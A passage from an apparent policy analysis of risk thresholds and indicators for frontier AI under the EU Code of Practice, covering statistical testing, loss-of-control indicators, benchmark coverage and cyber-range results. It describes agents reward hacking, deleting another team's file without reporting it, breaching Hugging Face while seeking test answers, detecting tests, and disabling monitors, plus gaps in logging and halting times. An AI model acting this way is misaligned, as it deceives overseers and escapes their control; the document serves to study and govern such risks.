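| METR's template: cyber offence | The model could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, for no more than human experts would cost | With 50% reliability, it solves "offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours" |
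| METR's template: loss of control through AI research | The model could speed up AI development beyond what oversight can handle | With 50% reliability, it completes machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it makes researchers more than twice as fast |
| METR's template: loss of control through sabotage | The model could sabotage safety-critical work inside the company | It could cause one of several listed outcomes, such as disabling the systems that monitor it; no score |
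| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Sabotage by a widely trusted model could lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" | The company judges such sabotage plausible; no score |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | AI could replace the company's researchers or dramatically accelerate progress | It could replace all of them at no more than five times the cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress |

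METR's cyber tier comes closest to what the Code means by measurable. A developer could collect a set of challenges, time human experts on them and count how many of the eight-hour ones its model solves. But the 50% figure is convenient for measurement and does not represent an acceptable level of harm. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs a much lower success rate. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Once a model reaches the tier, the Code requires the developer to define a higher one.

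Loss of control is harder to put into numbers. METR's numerical tier measures skill at AI research, which could lead to a loss of control but isn't the same as a tendency to resist control. Both METR and Anthropic rely on judgement when assessing sabotage. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument instead. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

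Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company has signed the Code, which requires tiers for cyber offence, so it has to define them in a different document.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or already had the required safeguards. In February 2026, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In its reports, the company now explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and in some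 cases it may take into account the risks that competitors create anyway. The Code's rules on risk acceptance don't mention benefits or competitors.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research had its first major test in November 2026. Under the policy, the pace of progress has doubled when the company makes as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. If a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of training methods, the effective increase is ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the difference, rather than factors such as more staff or chips.

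On 10 November, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading, while the report concerns a single model.

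There is a good argument for counting expectations. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. Anthropic has acknowledged that in the past it recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

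The Code also requires developers to act on risks they can foresee. But an outsider can repeat a test more easily than a forecast. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. A supervisor that received only this statement could not tell whether another company with the same data would reach the same conclusion. Under the Code, the AI Office would at least have grounds to ask for the forecast and its assumptions.

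Meeting the threshold does not stop Anthropic from training more powerful models. The company plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, strengthen its security and publish risk reports with outside review. Its policy commits it to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and it lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. This commitment applies only while the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

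### Who should set the level

Developers know more about their models than regulators do. They train the models, can test them without safeguards, see the results first and can change their tests quickly. If a regulator wrote a benchmark score into a rule, within a year every new model might exceed it, or companies might have trained their models to stay just under it. If Anthropic can't specify the decisive evaluations in advance, a regulator with less information is unlikely to do better.

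Even when risk can be measured, someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable. That decision affects people who have no say in a company's plans, such as residents of a town that might lose its water. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare it to choosing a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Knowing how to build engines doesn't entitle a car manufacturer to make that choice for everyone else. A developer also has a reason to accept more risk, because it earns money from releasing a model and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

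Competition makes this problem worse. Anthropic rewrote its policy because it believed that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI development proceeds. If that is right, even a company that wants a strict limit on risk can't maintain it alone. Anthropic accepts this and recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate.

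Supervisors also have weaknesses. Officials may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but is unlikely to notice a useful product they delayed. They may also depend on companies for data and expertise. An authority in one country cannot stop a developer elsewhere from accepting more risk, which is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards.

On balance, there is a stronger case for letting public authorities decide how much harm is tolerable, provided that developers still propose the tests. A supervisor might set the maximum acceptable annual probability that a model contributes to a prolonged water outage in a large town. The developer would then define tiers, explain how they relate to that probability and submit its evidence. The AI Office could begin to do this under the existing Code by rejecting weak justifications and publishing its reasons.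 Setting a number would take longer, and the number would be useful only if someone could check whether a model meets it.

### Numerical goals in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries do set numerical targets for acceptable risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should raise nearby residents' risk of prompt accidental death by no more than 0.1%. For an average American, that is an added risk of about 5 in 10 million per year. Engineers usually work with a more practical goal of no more than one accident that seriously damages the reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Levy and Perl explain that in aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours.

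Nobody could verify these numbers by watching one plant or aircraft, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead break the system into parts whose failure rates they know from tests and long use, and calculate how the parts could fail together. If a reactor has two cooling pumps and each fails once in 100 starts, both will fail once in 10,000 starts, as long as the failures are independent. A flood that reaches both pumps would invalidate the calculation, so engineers also look for common causes like this.

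This method does not work well for an AI model. A neural network has no separate pumps with known failure rates, and nobody can yet calculate from its billions of adjustable numbers how likely it is to deceive. The method works better for the safeguards around a model, such as input filters, human approval and limits on access. Even there, an attacker may look for a request that defeats several safeguards at once, whereas the failures in a reactor calculation are mostly accidental.

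### Testing for rare failures

If a developer can't calculate a failure rate from the parts, it can try to establish one by testing the whole model. Suppose the model fails with probability *p* in each trial. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough failure-free trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

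(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the model fails once, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials. The aviation goal would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

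For AI, 30,000 trials can be feasible. If each trial is an eight-hour task for an agent, 1,000 copies running in parallel could finish all 240,000 hours of work in ten days. But even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that performed a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day, so a supervisor would also have to consider how serious each failure might be.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes independent trials, in which one result doesn't help predict the next once the overall failure rate is known. It also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the model will be used. AI tests rarely satisfy these assumptions.

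Test questions tend to be variations on a smaller set of scenarios. A developer might produce its 30,000 trials by writing 100 scenarios and making 300 versions of each with different names and details. If a model behaves safely in one version, it will probably behave safely in the others. Statisticians can adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 300 versions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is about 31, so the 30,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 970 independent ones. That would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 320 rather than 1 in 10,000.

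A model may also detect that it is being tested, in which case the trials are not independent. Thirty thousand clean runs would then show only that the model behaves well when it detects a test. Anthropic gives this possibility as one reason it does not guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on sabotage.

With cyber offence, attackers choose the inputs. A model might refuse 30,000 typical requests for help with an attack and still comply with one unusual wording, which people could then share and reuse. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. A developer that updates a model also cannot assume that earlier test results still apply.

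### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl want numerical goals for AI despite these difficulties. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then use statistical tools to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system would receive a certificate only if that limit was no higher than the authority's figure. Another tester could repeat the procedure.

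The first tool, RoMA, does not need access to the model's internals. To test an automatic braking system, for example, it takes a picture of a pedestrian, makes many random changes such as glare or noise, and records the network's confidence in its top wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA can use the tail of the curve to estimate the probability that a wrong answer will score highest, even if this never happened in the test. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error.

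RoMA has performed well on small networks. Levy and Perl report that its estimates for a 300-neuron network for avoiding aircraft collisions came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. With language models, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution when the random changes are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then doesn't hold. In one such test, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. An error of that size is small for most purposes, but it is 17 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

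gRoMA calculates its margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution of scores but needs a very large number of samples. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, it requires at least ln(20) / (2 × 0.0001²) samples, or about 150 million, even if every sample gets a perfect score. Simply counting failure-free trials would require 30,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe systems. Their braking example uses aviation's figure of one in a billion as the target, but it describes the procedure and does not certify a real system.

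The proposal does not cover the main dangers that the frontier AI laws address. RoMA measures accidental errors and excludes malicious attacks, which rules out most of cyber offence. Its certificate covers only the agreed range of inputs, and an agent that finds a new way to escape supervision would be outside that range. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

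Their division of work is more useful than their statistical tools because it requires a public authority to state, before a company starts testing, how much failure it will accept. A supervisor could try this first on a narrow safeguard, such as the filter that blocks requests for help hacking industrial control systems. It could set the highest share of harmful requests that may get through and keep its own test requests secret so that developers couldn't train the filter on them. The measured share would apply only to requests like those tested, and the supervisor would have to replace the test requests as attackers found new wordings.

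## Choosing indicators for loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest of the Code's mandatory risks to measure, because control is a relationship between people and a system, and most tests score only the model. A filter that blocks hacking requests is easier to test because it is one part of a system, and a tester can count the requests that get past it.

Suppose two companies use the same model to maintain their software. At the first, engineers review every change the model makes, and any of them can stop it within a minute. At the second, the model approves most of its own changes, and the one engineer who knows how to stop it is on holiday. Any test of the model alone would give both companies the same score, but only the first is reliably in control.

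The usual way of estimating a risk, multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, also does not work for loss of control. Analysts of cyberattacks can divide an attack into steps using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and decades of records help them estimate how likely each step is. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a frequency. They also consider tests of propensity too immature to supply reliable figures. A developer that used the method anyway would have to guess nearly all the probabilities.

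### Research definitions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control from AI and other industries and found no common one. In car safety the term can refer to a vehicle turning away from the driver's intended path, and in aviation to an aircraft leaving its flight path. AI researchers disagree about how capable a system must be before people can lose control of it, and about whether control counts as lost if people can get it back.

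Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring process on a company's computing cluster, and engineers need six hours to bring it back under control. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, reserves "loss of control" for systems with "no clear path to regaining control", so this event would not qualify. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines the term to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so on a literal reading the event would qualify however quickly the engineers regained control. The Code's wording lies somewhere in between, since it does not require the loss to be permanent. Two companies with identical histories could therefore report different numbers of loss-of-control events, depending on which definition each used.

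Stix and colleagues respond by dividing loss of control into degrees, based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They separate deviations from bounded loss of control using the level of economic damage at which the US Department of Homeland Security treats an event as national. They caution that none of the boundaries is exact.

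These degrees would help a supervisor sort events after they happen and discourage it from treating every disobedient agent as an emergency. They are less useful for deciding what to watch beforehand. When Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on their scales, they used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. An agent that disabled a laboratory's monitoring for a month and did nothing else would score very low on both, although a supervisor would want to hear about it before almost anything else.

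Carlucci and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to turn into measurements. It covers internal use, where agents may be able to change the developer's code, infrastructure and tests. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. A company can test each of these abilities by checking whether an agent stays within its permissions, whether an auditor can reconstruct what it did, whether engineers can undo its changes, and how long they take to stop it. The definition gives no figures for "reliably" or "serious", and it would need adapting for a model that millions of customers use on their own systems.

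### Candidate indicators

The Code's distinction between capability, propensity and affordance gives three groups of indicators. The definition by Carlucci and colleagues suggests a fourth, the state of human oversight.

| Group | Indicator | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success rate at copying itself to another machine in a sealed test | Whether the model could keep running after its operators shut down the original | The test machine may be easier or harder to use than real ones |
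| Capability | Share of AI research projects it completes alone | Whether it could speed up AI development beyond what people can review | The same score could come from a model that follows every instruction |
| Propensity | Share of test runs in which it cheats or breaks a rule | How often it puts finishing a task above its operators' limits | The rate depends on the tasks, the instructions and the detector |
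| Propensity | Answers to questions about power and survival | Which preferences it expresses | Its answers may not match its actions as an agent |
| Affordance | Share of agents that can change safety-critical systems | How many agents could weaken the safeguards | One agent with broad access may matter more than 100 with narrow access |
| Affordance | Number of permissions an agent has but does not need | How much unnecessary risk the company accepts | A simple count gives trivial and dangerous permissions the same weight |
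| Oversight | Share of actions logged | How much an auditor could reconstruct | Nobody may read the logs, and the gaps may be in the most sensitive systems |
| Oversight | Share of changes a person reviews | How much work gets a human check | Reviewers may approve changes without understanding them |
| Oversight | Time to halt a system | Whether people can intervene fast enough | A planned drill leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem |

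Developers have the most experience with capability tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers escape scenarios for self-replication and examines how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. A convincing failure on such a test is reassuring, because a model that can't copy itself won't do so whatever its tendencies. A success is harder to interpret, because many of the relevant capabilities, such as planning a long project or writing software without help, are also what customers pay for, so nearly every new model will score higher than the last.

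Propensity tests examine what a model does with its abilities, but they cannot cover every route to a loss of control. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunctions. An agent with no tendency to resist its operators could still misread a configuration file and lock them out of a system.

Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with where an organisation uses an AI system, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do with them, because researchers know too little about how capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control. They would treat infrastructure, military use and AI research as high-stakes settings, and give an agent only the permissions its task requires. Permissions are a practical indicator because a company can list them from its own records without first settling whether a model is deceptive, though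 it would have to update the list often.

### Measuring human oversight

Time is the most promising measure of oversight because it connects the people to the system. They keep control of a harmful process only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

Carlucci and colleagues applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One concern was a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which is long compared with how fast agents act. Suppose engineers then need 10 minutes to decide what to do and 5 minutes to stop the agent, for a total of 45 minutes. If the agent can damage the company's backups within 20 minutes, the engineers will be too late, even if every safeguard works as designed. Cutting the time to stop the agent from 5 minutes to 1 would improve the number the company is most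 likely to report, but the total would still be 41 minutes.

The time until serious harm, on the right-hand side of the inequality, is harder to establish. It might be seconds for an agent that controls payments and weeks for one that slowly weakens a set of safety tests. A supervisor could not set a single maximum halting time for all systems, but it could require one for each scenario a developer has written.

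A high overall logging rate can hide gaps in sensitive systems. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and it logs 99% of them, 10,000 go unrecorded. That may be harmless if the gaps are random, but not if all 10,000 are in the system that trains the next model. Carlucci and colleagues list exclusions for certain categories of code among the things outsiders need to examine. A developer would therefore have to report the share of actions logged for each sensitive system as well as the overall figure.

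Human review can cover every change and still be superficial. Suppose agents propose 5,000 changes a day and 20 engineers spend eight hours each reviewing them. If a person must approve every change, the company can report that it reviews 100%, but each change gets less than two minutes. People also tend to trust what an automated system proposes. The share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch would be a better indicator than the share of changes they review, although the planted faults would have to resemble the ones that matter.

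A supervisor could answer some questions about oversight without any new measurement, by asking companies who holds each responsibility. Carlucci and colleagues could not find in the public record who held four important responsibilities, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the duty to assess catastrophic risk. They found someone with the authority to expand a model's use but nobody with a matching authority to reduce it. Companies may well have assigned these roles internally, and other analysts might have listed different gaps.

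A company would also have to recheck these figures regularly, because monitoring may get harder over time. The UK AI Security Institute has argued this in its research, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### What public benchmarks cover

Benchmarks are an obvious source of indicators because they are cheap to run and easy to compare. In 2025, very few of the popular ones were related to loss of control. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They chose five benchmarks that leading developers cited in public documents and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions.

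The researchers used an AI model to sort the questions. To check it, human experts first labelled a sample of 597. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The model they selected, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and then classified the whole collection.

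More than 100,000 questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, and 56,249 tested discriminatory bias. Only 844 questions, or 0.4% of the collection, related to loss of control. None tested evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

Even 0.4% overstates how much the questions cover loss of control. Of the 844 questions, 813 fell under misalignment with human intent, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model that knows these theories may still ignore an instruction to stop. The remaining 31 questions covered autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking.

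The percentage also depends on how Prandi and colleagues matched capabilities and propensities to risks, because the Code lists them without specifying which belong to which risk. They counted 642 questions on manipulation and deception only towards harmful manipulation, although the Code also lists deception as a source of loss of control. Adding those questions to the loss-of-control count would nearly double the figure, to about 0.8%, while removing the misalignment questions would reduce it to 0.02%.

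A low result was likely because the collection contained no benchmark designed to test loss of control. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Their result therefore shows that the best-known public benchmarks could contribute little in 2025, not that developers had failed to test for the risk. Counting questions is also a crude way to measure coverage, because an exercise in which an agent spends a day running a simulated company would count the same as one multiple-choice question about philosophy.

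*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents scores for the Code's four mandatory risks. Its dashboard, published in September 2026, rates 18 models using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Because a legal category is broad and a benchmark usually tests one narrow behaviour, the pipeline links each benchmark to a specific harm and then links that harm to a category. For instance, questions about whether a model wants more power might be linked to the harm of an AI system seeking power, and that harm to loss of control. Anyone who disagrees with a link can find and change it, which is not possible when a developer reports only a final score.

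The researchers first give each model the published version of an item but don't score the result, because the model may have memorised the answer. They then reword the item, change its tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider. They also place the item in a simulated workplace with documents and earlier messages. Users can view either the average or the worst result for each item. A model that scored 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four versions would average 70, but its worst-case score would be 10. Across the 18 models, switching from the average to the worst case lowered scores by 14 to 37 points.

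For loss of control, all of this depends on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. In the worst-case view, Anthropic's models score 75.4 out of 100 and Mistral's score 25.2. These scores measure models' answers to a questionnaire, not their permissions, logging or anyone's ability to stop them. A human rater judged that 23 of 24 reworded loss-of-control items preserved the original harm, but this confirms only that the new versions test the same thing.

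The dashboard also lets users take capability into account. If *s* is a model's safety score, *c* is its score on a general capability index and *w* is the weight given to capability, the combined score is

*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose a very capable model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, while a weaker model has scores of 65 and 30. With no weight on capability, the first model ranks as safer, by 80 to 65. With a weight of one half, its score is √(80 × (100 − 60)), or about 57, and the weaker model's is √(65 × (100 − 30)), or about 67. The ranking reverses without any new evidence. The right weight depends on how much extra danger a capable model poses, which is what a supervisor would want to learn from the score.

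Emmerson and colleagues warn that the dashboard does not measure legal compliance, but readers may miss the warning. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard and answered a questionnaire, 20 said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### A worked example: how often agents cheat

Watching agents at work avoids some of the weaknesses of a questionnaire. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task, and Gray Swan classifies it under loss of control. The test covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

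*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 environments, with Gray Swan repeating each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

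The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

Deleting a colleague's file counts as at most a "deviation" on the scale used by Stix and colleagues. There is still a case for treating cheating as an early sign of something worse, because an agent that cheats puts its task above a limit people have set. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes a July incident, in which OpenAI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test, as reward hacking.

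A supervisor can use these rates to estimate how often a company's agents cheat only if their ordinary work resembles the test. On that assumption, agents that performed 100,000 tasks a day would cheat on 800 of them at a rate of 0.8%, and on 62,800 at a rate of 62.8%.

An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The number of cases in ordinary use would depend on how often that situation came up. If it made up 0.1% of the 100,000 daily tasks, the model would cheat about 20 times a day; at 10%, it would cheat about 2,000 times. If the scenario involved clearing shared storage, a company that used agents mainly for that task might see much more cheating than the score suggests.

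A low rate is also uncertain because it rests on few cases. If a model cheated in 8 of 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.35% and 1.6%, or 350 to 1,600 cases in 100,000 tasks. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the real range would be wider.

Instructions can change the cheating rate too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, but stricter instructions increased cheating in four models. A business that gives its agents careful instructions may therefore see less cheating than a test with looser instructions would find, though this isn't guaranteed.

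Sometimes the instructions determine whether an action is cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are few, but the difference is too large to be chance. Some of the behaviour in the original experiment may have been a misunderstanding, although the model never disclosed that it had used the program. A supervisor that wants comparable rates of cheating would have to standardise the rules of the task as well as the scoring.

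Agents increasingly work in teams, where results for a single agent may not hold. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating can therefore spread between agents rather than arising independently in each one. If a company's 800 expected cases can set off others, the daily total might be close to zero for weeks and then jump into the thousands.

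A reported rate includes only the cheating that someone detects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. If a detector catches 80% of cheating, a measured rate of 0.8% corresponds to a true rate of 1%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes building known loopholes into test tasks so that software can reliably record when an agent uses one. This solves the detection problem for those loopholes but does not measure cheating that nobody anticipated.

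A rate also doesn't show how much harm each case does. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. User reports provide some information about severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 40.7% negligible and 3.4% severe. The 3.4% figure is a poor basis for estimating how many of 800 daily cases are severe, because only 6% of the complaints concern reward hacking, nobody has verified them, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a skipped test. The collection also doesn't record how many tasks went well, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

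The tracker is more useful for comparing models than for predicting events. Every model faces the same scenarios, and the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to explain by chance. A supervisor could reasonably ask the developer of a model near the top of that range what permissions its agents have and how quickly someone can stop them. Small differences, such as between 0.8% and the 1.1% that Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Sol, would not justify treating two developers differently.

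## Choosing indicators for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure

Cyberattacks are easier to test than loss of control. A tester can build a network, instruct a model to break into it and count how often it succeeds. But the laws are meant to prevent damage to services people depend on, and a model can be very good at breaking into computers without being able to cut off a town's water.

### From cyber skill to damage

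Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a water utility's pumps and demand a ransom. A model's cyber skill can lead to a town losing its water only if several other conditions hold, and tests of the model cover only some of those conditions.

| Link | What must be true | What model tests observe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone with money and a motive chooses this utility | Nothing |
| Access | The attacker can use a capable model without its safeguards and can get into the utility's network | Whether the safeguards hold; many attack simulations start inside the network |
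| Success against defences | The attacker reaches the control system before the staff notice and respond | Progress through a simulated network, usually with nobody defending it |
| Physical or service effect | Interfering with the control system stops the water | Very little; a few tests simulate a control system |
| Slow recovery | The staff cannot quickly restore supply by hand or from backups | Nothing |

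Attackers who break into a utility's office computers still face a real obstacle in reaching its pumps. Utilities run their machinery with operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, these systems share many elements with ordinary IT but also control things like the pressure in a pipeline or the state of a circuit breaker. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, lists specialised protocols and real-time constraints among the barriers to transferring skills from ordinary IT. Hospitals are more exposed in this respect, because an attacker who locks staff out of patient records may force them to cancel operations without touching any machinery.

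The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid overcame all of these obstacles except the last. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) describes it as the first documented attack on critical operational technology to cause a large-scale blackout. But crews restored power within hours by operating substations manually. If the grid had depended on automatic controls that nobody could bypass, the same intrusion could have done far more damage, and nobody could have predicted the difference by testing the attackers' skill.

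### Cyber ranges

The simplest cyber tests are questions about security, which measure a model's knowledge. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes these exercises as invaluable for judging whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks. But each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines.

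The UK's AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

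Another range, Cooling Tower, is closer to an infrastructure attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As The Decoder reported, both models got stuck on the ordinary IT steps before the control system, so their failure was little evidence of whether they could attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A supervisor that had taken the April failure as proof that models could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong a month later.

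Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 independent attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A supervisor could narrow that range by asking for more runs, but this would not make the simulation more realistic. In AISI's simulations, the models had network access from the start and faced no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

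The lack of defenders also affects how to interpret repeated attempts. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, an attacker could keep trying against an undefended network, but at a utility with working alarms, one failed attempt might alert the staff and make later attempts harder.

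AISI is developing ranges with active defences. Exercises for human defenders show what a more realistic test could look like. SANS reports that in April 2026 more than 4,000 experts from 41 nations defended simulated national infrastructure in Locked Shields, an exercise that used real equipment and industrial protocols. A supervisor could ask developers to enter a model on the attacking side of a smaller exercise like this. Such an exercise would be too slow and expensive to repeat for every release, but it could show how far results from undefended ranges overstate a model's success.

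Test conditions can also hide what a model can do. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates the models' ability. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance would still improve with more. Two developers could therefore report different scores for equally capable models because one stopped its tests earlier. A supervisor that wanted comparable scores would have to specify the computing budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

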